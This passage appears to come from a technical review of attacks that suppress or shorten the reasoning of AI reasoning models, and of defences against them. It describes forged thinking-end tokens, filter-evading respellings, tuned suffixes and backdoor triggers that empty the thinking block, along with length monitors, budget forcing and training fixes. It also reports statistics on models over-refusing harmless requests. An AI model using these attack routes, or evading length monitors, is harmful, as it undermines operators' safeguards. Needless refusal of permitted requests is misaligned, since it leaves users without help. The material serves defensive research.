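Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) make the most detailed case against the view that reasoning makes models safer, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They tested four open models on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written as jailbreaks, and on 2,885 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The harmless prompts measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Without them, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Four classifier models judged whether each final response was a refusal.

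Ri and colleagues first tested how early they could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. At each token, a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, that reflects what it has read so far. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the representation at the first token of the thinking block.

Ri and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. They report values from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models, and from 0.90 to 0.97 when they pooled harmful and harmless prompts. For yes-or-no predictions, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%.

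A classifier given only the first token of the reasoning predicted the outcome little better than chance. The predictive signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, just before the reasoning began.

Predicting an outcome early doesn't prove that the reasoning had no part in it. The reasoning can still matter in cases where the prediction is wrong, and perhaps in some where it is right. Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision may be reasonable for clear-cut prompts, so they went on to interfere with the reasoning.

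### What the reasoning changed

For each prompt, they sampled eight chains of reasoning and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the eight responses that are refusals, and averaged it over all the cuts at the same length. For a single cut, the measure is 0 when all eight responses agree and about 0.44 when one differs. If each response were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. In every model, the average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning and fell further as the reasoning continued.

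Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. Their measure by itself shows only that responses from the same point agree with one another. A model that complied eight times out of eight at 20% and refused eight times out of eight at 100% would score zero at both points. But they also tracked the overall rates of compliance and refusal at each point. On most of the models, more reasoning tended to raise compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

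The comparison closest to a complete think-less attack was between thinking and not thinking at all. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt in both modes and took the majority outcome. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way. The rest mostly moved in one direction for each model:

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Main effect of thinking |
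|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

(The percentages are for normal operation, with thinking on.)

Thinking made three of the models more willing to answer prompts and one, gpt-oss-20b, more cautious. It didn't make any of them both refuse more harmful prompts and answer more harmless ones. Emptying the thinking block would therefore tend to make the first three refuse more often, and only gpt-oss-20b would become easier to misuse. Qwen3-8B was poorly protected anyway, since it already complied with almost nine in ten of the harmful prompts.

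The models Ri and colleagues studied can change their decision by reasoning, but they seldom do, even when their reasoning looks like deliberation. The researchers had other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched sides at least once. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response, and about three quarters happened when at least 95% of the possible responses already had the same outcome. Switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the new sentences.

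The largest of the four models has about 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. They also tested only whether models refuse or comply, not whether an agent that comes across planted instructions on a web page can work out whose instructions to follow.

### Unusually long reasoning

More reasoning helped the o1 models on average, but their longest runs were less safe. Zaremba and colleagues grouped runs by the requested level of reasoning and compared the longest 5% in each group with runs of median length. The attack succeeded more often in the longest runs at every level except the lowest. The researchers describe these runs as unproductive loops and call the failure "nerd sniping", after the joke that an interesting puzzle can make a clever person stop whatever they are doing.

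The extra tokens may not have caused the failures, since a confusing input could make a model both reason for longer and be more likely to fail. Similarly, if short runs turn out to be safer, that may be because the model recognised those attacks immediately. Comparing long runs with short ones therefore can't show what a think-less attack would do. The budget-forcing experiments are more informative because they keep the prompts fixed.

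Zhao and colleagues showed that some attacks work by making a model reason for longer. Their attack succeeded on 36 of 50 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort, 38 at low and 34 at high, so the effort setting made no clear difference. Adding a think-less prompt to an attack like this would probably be pointless, because it would shorten the reasoning that the attack is meant to lengthen.

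### A rule to apply or a judgement to make

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they gave the same models the same budgets on all three tests. Reasoning helped when the prompt contained a rule and made little difference when the model had to judge harm for itself. Applying a rule takes several steps, such as finding it, working out which part of the prompt it covers and checking the answer against it. A model that stops after 100 tokens may not finish them. Recognising a harmful request may take only one step, done as the model reads the prompt. The early signal that Ri and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation.

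Vague rules also limit what reasoning can achieve. Zaremba and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past and attacked o1 models with many examples. The attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help. When they read the responses, they found that some of the supposed failures were general accounts of how people had once plagiarised, which break no law. Human judges also often disagree about such cases.

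The choice of grader can matter more than the length of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied about 30% of the time on SORRY-Bench, while Ri and colleagues, who used different graders and settings, found 51.5%.

The task doesn't explain every result, though. The Posterior Attack is a jailbreak, but longer reasoning stopped it almost every time on gpt-oss-20b. In Ri and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b was also the only model that thinking made more cautious, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b likewise gave safe responses more often at medium effort than at low. Training is a likely reason. A method called deliberative alignment trains models to reason over explicit safety principles before they answer. A model trained this way can recall a rule that isn't in the prompt, so judging a harmful request becomes more like applying a written rule. The R1 distillations, by contrast,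 learnt to reason by imitating R1's output, which doesn't necessarily teach them to check for harm as they reason.

Even with the same model and task, the result can reverse depending on whether the reasoning is visible, as happened in the passcode tests.

These differences matter to an attacker choosing a target, but the averages can falsely reassure an operator. Suppose reasoning changes a model's response to 10 of 100 jailbreaks, turning six refusals into compliance and four cases of compliance into refusals. Removing the reasoning would then make the model slightly safer on average. But an attacker can take the jailbreaks that fail, add a think-less prompt to each, and keep the four that now work.

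## Detecting and preventing unusually short reasoning

Unlike many other attacks, a think-less attack leaves a sign that software around the model can detect by counting reasoning tokens. Zaremba and colleagues call the attack "observable" and suggest that monitors could flag unusually short reasoning, though they did not build or test such a monitor. An operator can add a monitor to a model that someone else trained, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The monitor needs only the token count, so it can work even where the developer hides the reasoning.

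### What counts as unusually short

A single cut-off for all requests would work badly, because models also reason briefly about easy questions. In the urgency tests by Wang and colleagues, a 70B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 normally averaged 464 tokens on school mathematics and 5,106 on very hard science questions. Flagging any reasoning under 500 tokens would flag an average school problem but miss an attack that cut the reasoning on a science question to 600 tokens.

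A better monitor would compare each run with earlier runs of the same kind of task at the same setting. The operator could record reasoning lengths in ordinary traffic and flag any run that falls among the shortest 1%. That would flag about 1% of ordinary requests, as long as the traffic stays similar.

How many attacks this catches depends on how much they shorten the reasoning. In a hypothetical example, the median run is 800 tokens, about two thirds of runs fall between 400 and 1,600, and the lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The shortest 1% of runs are those under about 160 tokens. An attack that cuts every run to a ninth of its usual length would push about 80% of them below that threshold, while one that halves every run would push only about 9% below it. The monitor is weak against modest cuts, but an operator can make up for those by requesting more reasoning.

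The operator also has to judge the kind of task without relying on the attacker's text. If a small model reads the whole prompt to predict how much reasoning it needs, text that makes a request look trivial may lower both the prediction and the actual reasoning, so the run will look normal. Against prompt injection, the operator can base the prediction on the user's question alone, without the web page. This doesn't work for a jailbreak, where the attacker writes the whole message, so the operator has to compare the reasoning length with what is normal for the application.

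Reasoning can also move from the thinking block into the answer, as in the spillover attack on DeepSeek-R1. A monitor that measures only the length of the thinking block would flag such runs, but one that measures the combined length of the block and the answer might not. An operator should record both lengths, since the first can reveal tampering with the format and the second is closer to the amount of reasoning.

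In the spillover attack, the model also writes the closing token early and often writes it again later, on a line of its own in the answer. Cui and Zuo propose checking answers for these stray tokens, but they report no test of how many attacks this would catch.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Here is an invented example. A service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are think-less attacks. Its monitor catches 80% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other requests. That gives 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that a flagged request is an attack is

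$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%.$$

An operator who blocks every flagged request will refuse about 125 ordinary requests for each attack stopped. The operator can't easily have people check the flagged requests either, since at one minute each, the reviews would take 168 hours of work a day.

A defender could instead rerun flagged requests with more reasoning. Suppose that an attack succeeds 75% of the time when the model reasons briefly and 5% of the time when it reasons at length, and that a rerun uses twice as much reasoning as an average request.

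| Response to an alarm | Successful attacks per day | Ordinary requests refused per day | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 75 | 0 | None |
| Block | 15 | 9,999 | None |
| Rerun with more reasoning | 19 | 0 | About 2% |

Rerunning lets through four more attacks a day than blocking does, but it avoids blocking almost 10,000 ordinary users. It also uses far less compute than doubling the reasoning on every request. Blocking makes more sense when one successful attack would do great harm, such as when an agent can transfer money. Even then, the operator could block only the transfer and let the rest of the task continue.

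The rerun has to change more than the setting, because the attacker's text might stop the reasoning early at every setting. The operator would have to force the thinking block to stay open or remove the suspicious text, and then check the length again. A rerun can't undo an email that the first run already sent, so the monitor should check the length when the thinking block closes, before the model answers or calls a tool. If the model can call tools while it reasons, the monitor has to check before each risky call.

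Repeated alarms are better evidence than a single one. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary customer who sent 20 requests would have about a 1 in 750,000 chance of setting off five or more. But they won't be independent, since a customer who asks only easy questions may set off alarms repeatedly. For prompt injections, the operator should count alarms by web page or document rather than by customer, because the customer may be innocent.

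### Forcing a minimum amount of reasoning

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an operator can use budget forcing to set a minimum length for every request. Until the model has written $m$ reasoning tokens, the software sets the probability of the closing token to zero and scales up the others. If the closing token had probability $p_t$, every other token $v$ gets

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1 - p_t}.$$

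The attacker's text may still push $p_t$ near 1, but the model can't end the reasoning block. This defense requires control over how the model generates tokens. Someone who runs an open model has that control, while a customer of a closed model depends on what the developer offers.

A minimum reasoning length wastes the most tokens on easy requests. Suppose, in another invented example, that half of a service's requests normally take 100 reasoning tokens and the other half take 2,000. A minimum of 500 tokens would make each easy request use five times as much reasoning and raise the total by 19%. It wouldn't normally affect hard requests, but an attack could still cut their reasoning to a quarter of its usual length. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of task would waste fewer tokens and protect hard requests better, but the operator would again have to judge the task without trusting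 the attacker.

The added tokens may also help little, because the model may just repeat itself or the attacker may give it something else to think about. The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues built sometimes found "distraction" attacks, which got the model to spend its reasoning on tasks unrelated to the policy. These attacks can use an abnormally large amount of reasoning, so they would meet any minimum, and a monitor that flags only short runs would miss them.

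In an appendix, Ri and colleagues tested whether forcing a model to reason longer changes what it refuses. They used the same four models and prompts as in their comparison of thinking and not thinking, but blocked the token that closes the reasoning, so each model continued past its natural end until it had used up an extra budget.

The rates of refusal and compliance barely moved. The extra tokens did not help the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

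This is fairly strong evidence that a longer minimum won't fix bad refusal decisions. It is weaker evidence about think-less attacks, because the researchers added tokens to reasoning that had already finished, whereas reasoning that an attacker has cut off after 15 tokens may still have useful steps left. Longer reasoning helped the open models that Wu and colleagues tested to ignore planted instructions but hardly helped them refuse harmful requests, so a minimum is more promising against prompt injection than against jailbreaks.

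### Steering the reasoning as well as lengthening it

An operator can also insert text into the reasoning to direct it towards safety. Ri and colleagues tested three existing methods that do this without changing the weights. SafePath starts the thinking block with a five-word reminder to consider safety. PSR pauses after every 32 tokens, prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or not, and discards the latest piece if the text is classified as harmful. When the model's certainty about its next token rises suddenly, SafeRemind inserts a question about whether the request could involve harm, up to three times per prompt.

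These methods either had little effect or reduced compliance with harmful prompts but increased over-refusal. The tests did not involve think-less attacks, which would probably cause an additional problem for PSR and SafeRemind. In these tests, both methods worked only inside the thinking block, so they would have no effect if an attack emptied it. An operator would have to combine them with a minimum length for the thinking block.

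### Filtering reserved tokens from untrusted text

Monitors and minimum lengths respond to the loss of reasoning, while a filter is meant to prevent it by changing the model's input. The operator can delete forged markers from untrusted text or have the tokenizer encode them as ordinary text. The second option keeps the characters, so a harmless document that discusses chat templates stays intact, but the model no longer receives the reserved tokens.

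Operators can't assume that their software already encodes forged markers as ordinary text. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM, a popular program for running open models, passes a forged marker in a tool result to the model as a real reserved token. When they encoded the markers as ordinary text instead, their forged-turn attack was greatly weakened on every model family they tested except Qwen3.

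The standard option for this in the tokenizers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the site's 400 most-downloaded chat models. In 33 of them, used by 255 of the models, the option does not cover the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Forged blocks built only from these tokens worked 9 to 20 points more often than the same characters encoded as ordinary text. An operator who wants to stop forged thinking markers should therefore check that the filter covers them.

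Attackers can also adapt. The researchers let an attacker try 115 to 133 different spellings of the markers on each model, none of which used a reserved token, and then tested the best one on new cases:

| Model | Attack success without the filter | With the filter, best of six fixed respellings | With the filter, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
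| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On three of the models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector lies close to the reserved one. A filter that looks for known markers would miss such a token, so it works well against an attacker who copies a published template but poorly against one who can spend an afternoon searching for substitutes. These tests, too, forged turn markers rather than the marker that ends the thinking.

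Illendula and colleagues likewise found that removing thinking tags from the input was an unreliable defence whose effect varied from model to model.

Cui and Zuo also propose telling the model in the system prompt to ignore these tokens. They did not test this, and there is reason to doubt that it would stop a think-less attack. In the arithmetic tasks by Zaremba and colleagues, the prompt already told the model to ignore the attacker's passage, but the model often failed to do so when it reasoned only briefly. If a model needs to reason to apply a rule, the rule offers little protection against text that stops the reasoning.

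### Letting only the operator set the level

Filters for reserved tokens don't catch requests for less reasoning written in ordinary words. An operator could try to keep such requests from changing the amount of reasoning by sending the reasoning level as a separate setting and deleting typed commands that turn thinking off. Users who want fast answers could instead press a button, which an outsider who writes a web page can't do. The operator could then decide which tasks the button applies to.

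Full independence would be expensive, though. In the earlier formula $c = g(e, x)$, the length depends on the prompt $x$ partly for a good reason, which is that some questions are harder than others. A model that ignored $x$ would spend as much on "What is 2 + 2?" as on a difficult proof. But a model that adapts to difficulty has to estimate it from text that an attacker may have written. A reasonable compromise is to let the text raise the amount of reasoning freely but never lower it below a minimum $m(e)$ that depends only on the operator's setting:

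$$c = \max\{m(e),\ g(e, x)\}.$$

This combines operator control with budget forcing, so it has the same weakness, namely that the forced tokens may accomplish little.

Some operators can also add text where an attacker can't, such as at the start of the model's turn. Cui and colleagues found that starting DeepSeek-R1's output with a single space could effectively defend against a related attack that makes the model return an empty answer. The space doesn't restore any lost reasoning.

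### Matching the defence to the route

| How the attacker shortens the reasoning | Defence to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for haste or a bare answer | Minimum length | The forced tokens may be useless |
| Forges the end of the thinking | Encode reserved tokens as ordinary text | The attacker finds a spelling that the filter misses |
| Types a command that turns thinking off | Delete the command from untrusted text | The attacker asks for the same thing in other words |
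| Fools a router into choosing a fast model | Route without reading untrusted text | In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request itself |
| Plants a trigger during training | Flag empty thinking blocks | The operator may not know what normal length is |

A length monitor can miss a router downgrade if the fast model never reasons before it answers, because an empty thinking block is normal for that model. The operator should instead record which model the router chose and look for sensitive tasks that went to the fast one.

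Planted triggers are easier to detect from the length of the model's reasoning than from the content of the prompt. No filter could safely block a trigger that is an everyday question, but the backdoored models that Zhu and colleagues trained nearly always responded to their triggers with an empty thinking block. A monitor would flag an empty block on tasks where the model normally reasons. Forcing the block to stay open might restore some reasoning, though the model has learnt to answer such prompts without it. The operator would have to retrain or replace the model to remove the backdoor itself.

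## Training models to keep reasoning under attack

Besides using training to remove a backdoor, a developer could try to train a model so that hostile text no longer shortens its reasoning, so that it uses its reasoning to check for harm, or so that its answers stay safe even when the thinking block is empty. Most of the evidence on whether this works is indirect, because it comes from research on defenses against other attacks.

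### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *To Think or Not to Think*, the later version of their work on planted triggers, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried to train models to recover reasoning that an attack had suppressed.

They first measured how easily models could be made to skip their reasoning. Adding an empty thinking block to the template that formats the prompt made seven open models skip it on at least 90% of AIME problems. The version of the attack that needs no training uses a model's internals to tune a separate suffix for each question. Across eight models, these suffixes emptied the thinking block on 86% to 100% of MATH benchmark questions and 73% to 100% of AIME questions. On MATH, the attack needed 8 tuning steps for the smallest R1 distillation and 170 for the 32B one.

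Zhu and colleagues' defence, thinking recovery alignment, fine-tunes the model on examples designed to restore its reasoning. They claim only that it gives partial protection. The method aims to preserve the length of the reasoning, and an attacker who tunes a new suffix for every question will keep giving the model text it was not trained on.

Training that fully succeeded would also stop operators from turning thinking off, because they use the same empty block to do it. Zhu and colleagues themselves recommend closing the block early to save tokens or to stop reasoning that is becoming unsafe.

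A full test of this training would train a model on some kinds of prompts that shorten reasoning, attack it with other kinds, and count how many jailbreaks and injections succeed. Someone may have run such a test, but the methods below all come from work on other attacks, and their main tests include no prompts written to shorten reasoning.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly looks for the input that harms the model most and trains the model to handle it. For shortening prompts, the objective would be

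$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{s \in S}\ \ell(\theta;\ x + s)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ is a request, $S$ is the set of texts an attacker might add, and the loss $\ell$ is high when the model responds badly. The inner step finds the worst text for the current model, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. A developer with 500 shortening prompts could try them all on each request and train on the one that does the most damage.

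The choice of $\ell$ determines what the training protects. The model may learn to pad its reasoning if the loss penalises short reasoning. A loss that penalises harmful answers may teach it to refuse anyone who sounds hurried, unless the developer also adds the same attack texts to harmless requests and rewards helpful answers to them.

The objective covers only the texts in $S$, but an attacker can choose a text outside it. There are endless ways to ask for a quick answer, so good results on the training set don't guarantee that the model will resist a new prompt. The problem is unsolved even for images, where the set of allowed changes is easy to define. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* points out that this is true even of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures that researchers use as a toy problem.

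Adversarial training can still help a great deal. The three image-reading models in that study, which had received none, a little and a lot of this training, averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on four tasks under attack. The training also helped a model obey a security rule. The researchers told each model to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat that text. A higher score meant the model was less likely to repeat it. After 300 steps of the attack, the most heavily trained model scored 21.1 with the rule and 12.4 without it. The rule barely changed the lightly trained model's score and lowered the untrained model's.

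In that experiment, training protected the model's ability to apply a rule rather than the length of its reasoning. The scores are averages of only two runs, and the attacks were on pictures, but the result suggests combining adversarial training with explicit rules.

### Ranking instructions by source

A developer can also train a model to give instructions different weight depending on where they come from. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page or a tool has no authority. The developer would train the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the most trusted one.

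Ordinary data of this kind might not protect the length of the reasoning. A model could learn to ignore a planted command to send an email and still think less because the same page claimed that time was short. To cover this, the developer could add a penalty for lost reasoning:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \max\{0,\ L(q, d) - L(q, d + s)\}.$$

Here $L(q, d)$ is the average reasoning length for the user's question $q$ with a clean document $d$, $L(q, d+s)$ is the average length after someone plants the text $s$ in the document, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still reason briefly about easy questions, because the penalty applies only when untrusted text shortens its reasoning.

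This approach suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because a user is entitled to ask for a quick answer. It also depends on the model knowing where each piece of text came from, which forged turn markers can disguise. The ranking has to happen as the model reads, because text that stops the reasoning would also stop any ranking done during it.

### Teaching a model to reason about written rules

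Deliberative alignment aims to improve the quality of a model's reasoning by training it to reason over written safety rules. The leading version is proprietary, and Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that its details remain undisclosed.

STAR-1, an open method with a similar idea, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning based on written policies. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on an 8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, rose from 24.4% to 75.5%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model's helpfulness score fell from 90.4 to 78.4.

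On openly harmful requests, the trained model gave safe responses 77.0% of the time, but only 59.4% of the time when the researchers started its reasoning with text from a less safe model. These results don't show how much of the training's benefit would remain if an attack removed the reasoning altogether.

### Rewarding thought on doubtful requests

Kim and colleagues wanted a model to spend more reasoning on requests that need it. Their method, TARS, starts with a 1.5B model that has no habit of reasoning and fine-tunes it lightly on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 responding to harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning follows, on 2,000 prompts that include harmful requests, ordinary ones and harmless ones that look harmful. The reward is

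$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{for harmless prompts.} \end{cases}$$

A moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm. The safety reward is 1 if every score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest score. A separate model scores helpfulness. The format reward is 1 if the response contains the opening and closing thinking tokens in the right order, and 0 if not.

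This reward gives no credit for longer reasoning, and under the stated rule even an empty thinking block would earn the format reward. Yet the trained model reasoned for an average of 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it might not be qualified to give. Kim and colleagues interpret the difference as the model thinking harder about less clear-cut cases. The model also gave much longer answers to the advice requests (609 tokens against 165), so it may have used some of the extra reasoning to plan them.

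The training needed harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. When the researchers used only harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off, responses became much shorter and the model began refusing harmless requests. When every prompt is harmful, a model can earn the full safety reward with a stock refusal, which requires no reasoning. A developer who adds safety data without enough harmless prompts could therefore shorten a model's reasoning by accident.

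TARS also held up fairly well when an attack disrupted the reasoning. Kim and colleagues used GCG, a method that numerically tunes a string of tokens, to make the model begin a harmful answer right after its thinking block opened. They compared TARS with a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning:

| Under the GCG attack | TARS | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that closed the thinking block | 68.7% | 91.9% |
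| Attacks resisted when the block closed | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Attacks resisted when it did not close | 83.8% | 78.9% |

The attack broke the format more often with TARS, but the model was safer in both cases. In some responses, the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning block and then gave a safe answer. Kim and colleagues judged only the text after the closing token, so these responses counted as safe even though a user who could see the reasoning would have read the harmful answer.

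This experiment damaged the reasoning without shortening it. The researchers also opened the thinking block for the model every time, so they did not test whether the model would skip it. TARS mainly protects the quality of the reasoning. The length of the reasoning still depends on how doubtful the request looks, and an attacker can make a dangerous request look routine.

Rewarding models directly for longer reasoning could worsen their alignment. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that as models from several families reasoned more deeply, their accuracy on normal inputs rose but their alignment steadily declined.

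### Starting the reasoning badly on purpose

Reasoning models can usually recognise an unhelpful thought when asked about it, but *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* found that they struggle to recover when the same thought appears in their own reasoning. Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains them to recover.

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking, and 3,000 on mathematics. For half of the safety-related prompts, the researchers start the model's reasoning with 500 words taken from another model's reasoning. Harmful requests get an opening with a plan to help, and harmless ones get an opening with a plan to refuse. The model continues from there, and its reward depends only on the final response, so it scores well only if it abandons the plan it was given. The updates apply only to the tokens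 the model wrote.

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using two distillations of DeepSeek-R1:

| Safe responses, except in the last row | 8B, ordinary | 8B, RECAP | 14B, ordinary | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Same, with a flawed start to the reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
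| Same, with all the reasoning replaced | 70.3% | 98.1% | 73.5% | 96.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness score on XSTest | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

In the test that replaced all the reasoning, the model had to answer at once, whereas after a flawed start it could still reason. The ordinary models scored 9 and 7 percentage points lower when all their reasoning was replaced than when they were given a flawed start, but the RECAP models scored less than 2 points lower. This is good evidence that training can protect the answer even when the model does no reasoning of its own.

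But the thinking block in this test was full of unsafe text, whereas a think-less attack leaves it short or empty. RECAP had taught the models to distrust that kind of text, which an empty block doesn't contain. The two tests also differed in how much text the researchers inserted. Testing the same models with an empty block would take little effort.

RECAP doesn't seem to make models reason much longer. The 14B model trained with it used about as many tokens in total as its ordinary counterpart. Its reasoning was slightly longer on safety prompts and shorter in mathematics.

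Some of the design choices would probably matter for training on shortening prompts too. When the researchers inserted a flawed start to the reasoning for every harmful prompt instead of half, safety fell because the model never learnt to begin its reasoning safely on its own. Inserting safe openings worked worse than inserting none, since the model could earn its reward by following them. A developer should therefore mix attacked prompts with normal ones and never reward the model for going along with the attack.

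RECAP also helped against attacks that were not used in its training. Against GCG, the 8B model gave safe responses 88.1% of the time after RECAP, compared with 71.0% after ordinary training. Against one attack that disguises requests as code, it gave safe responses 81.9% of the time after RECAP and 57.1% after ordinary training.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed openings cover only a small part of the mistakes a model can make, and that the model's own mistakes change as training proceeds. During training, a second model labels each token of the reasoning safe or unsafe. When two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe, the software saves the reasoning up to the first unsafe point. The model later restarts from there and earns a reward for a safe and helpful response. Once the store of saved failures is full, new ones replace the oldest.

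Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 prompts and report better recovery than with other methods, including RECAP, especially on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The method trains models on reasoning that has visibly gone wrong, so it can miss think-less attacks. A model that stops reasoning after 15 tokens may write nothing unsafe before its answer, and the software would then have nothing to save. A developer could adapt the method by saving every prompt that led to unusually short reasoning and a harmful answer.

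### Making answers safe without any reasoning

In the last approach, the developer assumes that an attacker will sometimes empty the thinking block. The developer closes the block in some training examples and rewards the model for answering safely and helpfully anyway. This doesn't make the reasoning longer or better, but the model's answers suffer less when an attacker removes it.

As a comparison for TARS, Kim and colleagues removed all reasoning from the training data and used reinforcement learning on the answers alone. Averaged over four attacks, the resulting model balanced safety and helpfulness better than one fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, though not as well as TARS. Against GCG alone, the model fine-tuned on reasoning was safer. So good training on direct answers can work better than poor training on reasoning, but the best results needed both good training and reasoning.

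Training on reasoning may also improve direct answers. In the TARS model, the internal representations of attack and harmless prompts were further apart than in the comparison models, even before reasoning began. This is weak evidence, because the attack prompts came from GCG, which adds strange strings of tokens that a model could learn to recognise without understanding the request.

If the training examples have empty thinking blocks only on prompts of a certain kind, the model may learn to skip its reasoning on all prompts of that kind. Zhu and colleagues needed only 200 examples to teach models to skip their reasoning whenever a trigger appeared. Developers should therefore spread the empty blocks at random over harmful and harmless requests.

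### How existing defences performed

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on the four open models whose refusals they had studied. Three defences insert text into the reasoning, and six change the model's weights. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts the model complied with, and the second is the share of harmless prompts it refused.

| Defence | How it works | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
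|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | Inserts checks | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | Inserts reminders | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath | Inserts a safety opening | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | Trains on reasoning from written policies | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | Adds training on the sentence where reasoning turns safe | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
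| R1-ACT | Trains on early judgements of harm | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | Trains on the model's own safe responses | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | Rewards safety analysis in proportion to the risk | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | Trains on preferred reasoning found by search | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No defence lowered both the rate of compliance with harmful prompts and the rate of refusal of harmless ones on any of the four models. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, for example, RAPO cut compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised refusals from 21.2% to 49.9%.

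Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly make models refuse more, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures for Qwen3-8B look a little better, with RAPO lowering harmful compliance by 52 percentage points and raising over-refusal by 29. But Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything to begin with, and such a model can make this kind of gain just by refusing the requests it could already identify as most suspicious.

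Four of the six training methods made gpt-oss-20b comply with harmful requests more often. With STAR-1, its compliance rate nearly tripled. OpenAI had already given this model extensive safety training, and fine-tuning on reasoning from other sources may have overwritten some of it. A method that helps a weakly protected model can evidently make a better protected one less safe.

The defences did not increase real deliberation either. Without them, the four models' chains of reasoning averaged only 0.09 to 0.19 switches that significantly changed the final response. Inserting text usually reduced this number. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own reasoning, also reduced it, while STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train on reasoning from outside the model, left it about the same.

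These tests did not include shortening prompts, and a model that refuses automatically might resist such prompts well. If its reasoning seldom changes its decision, an attacker gains little by removing that reasoning. However, the model would also refuse some harmless requests.

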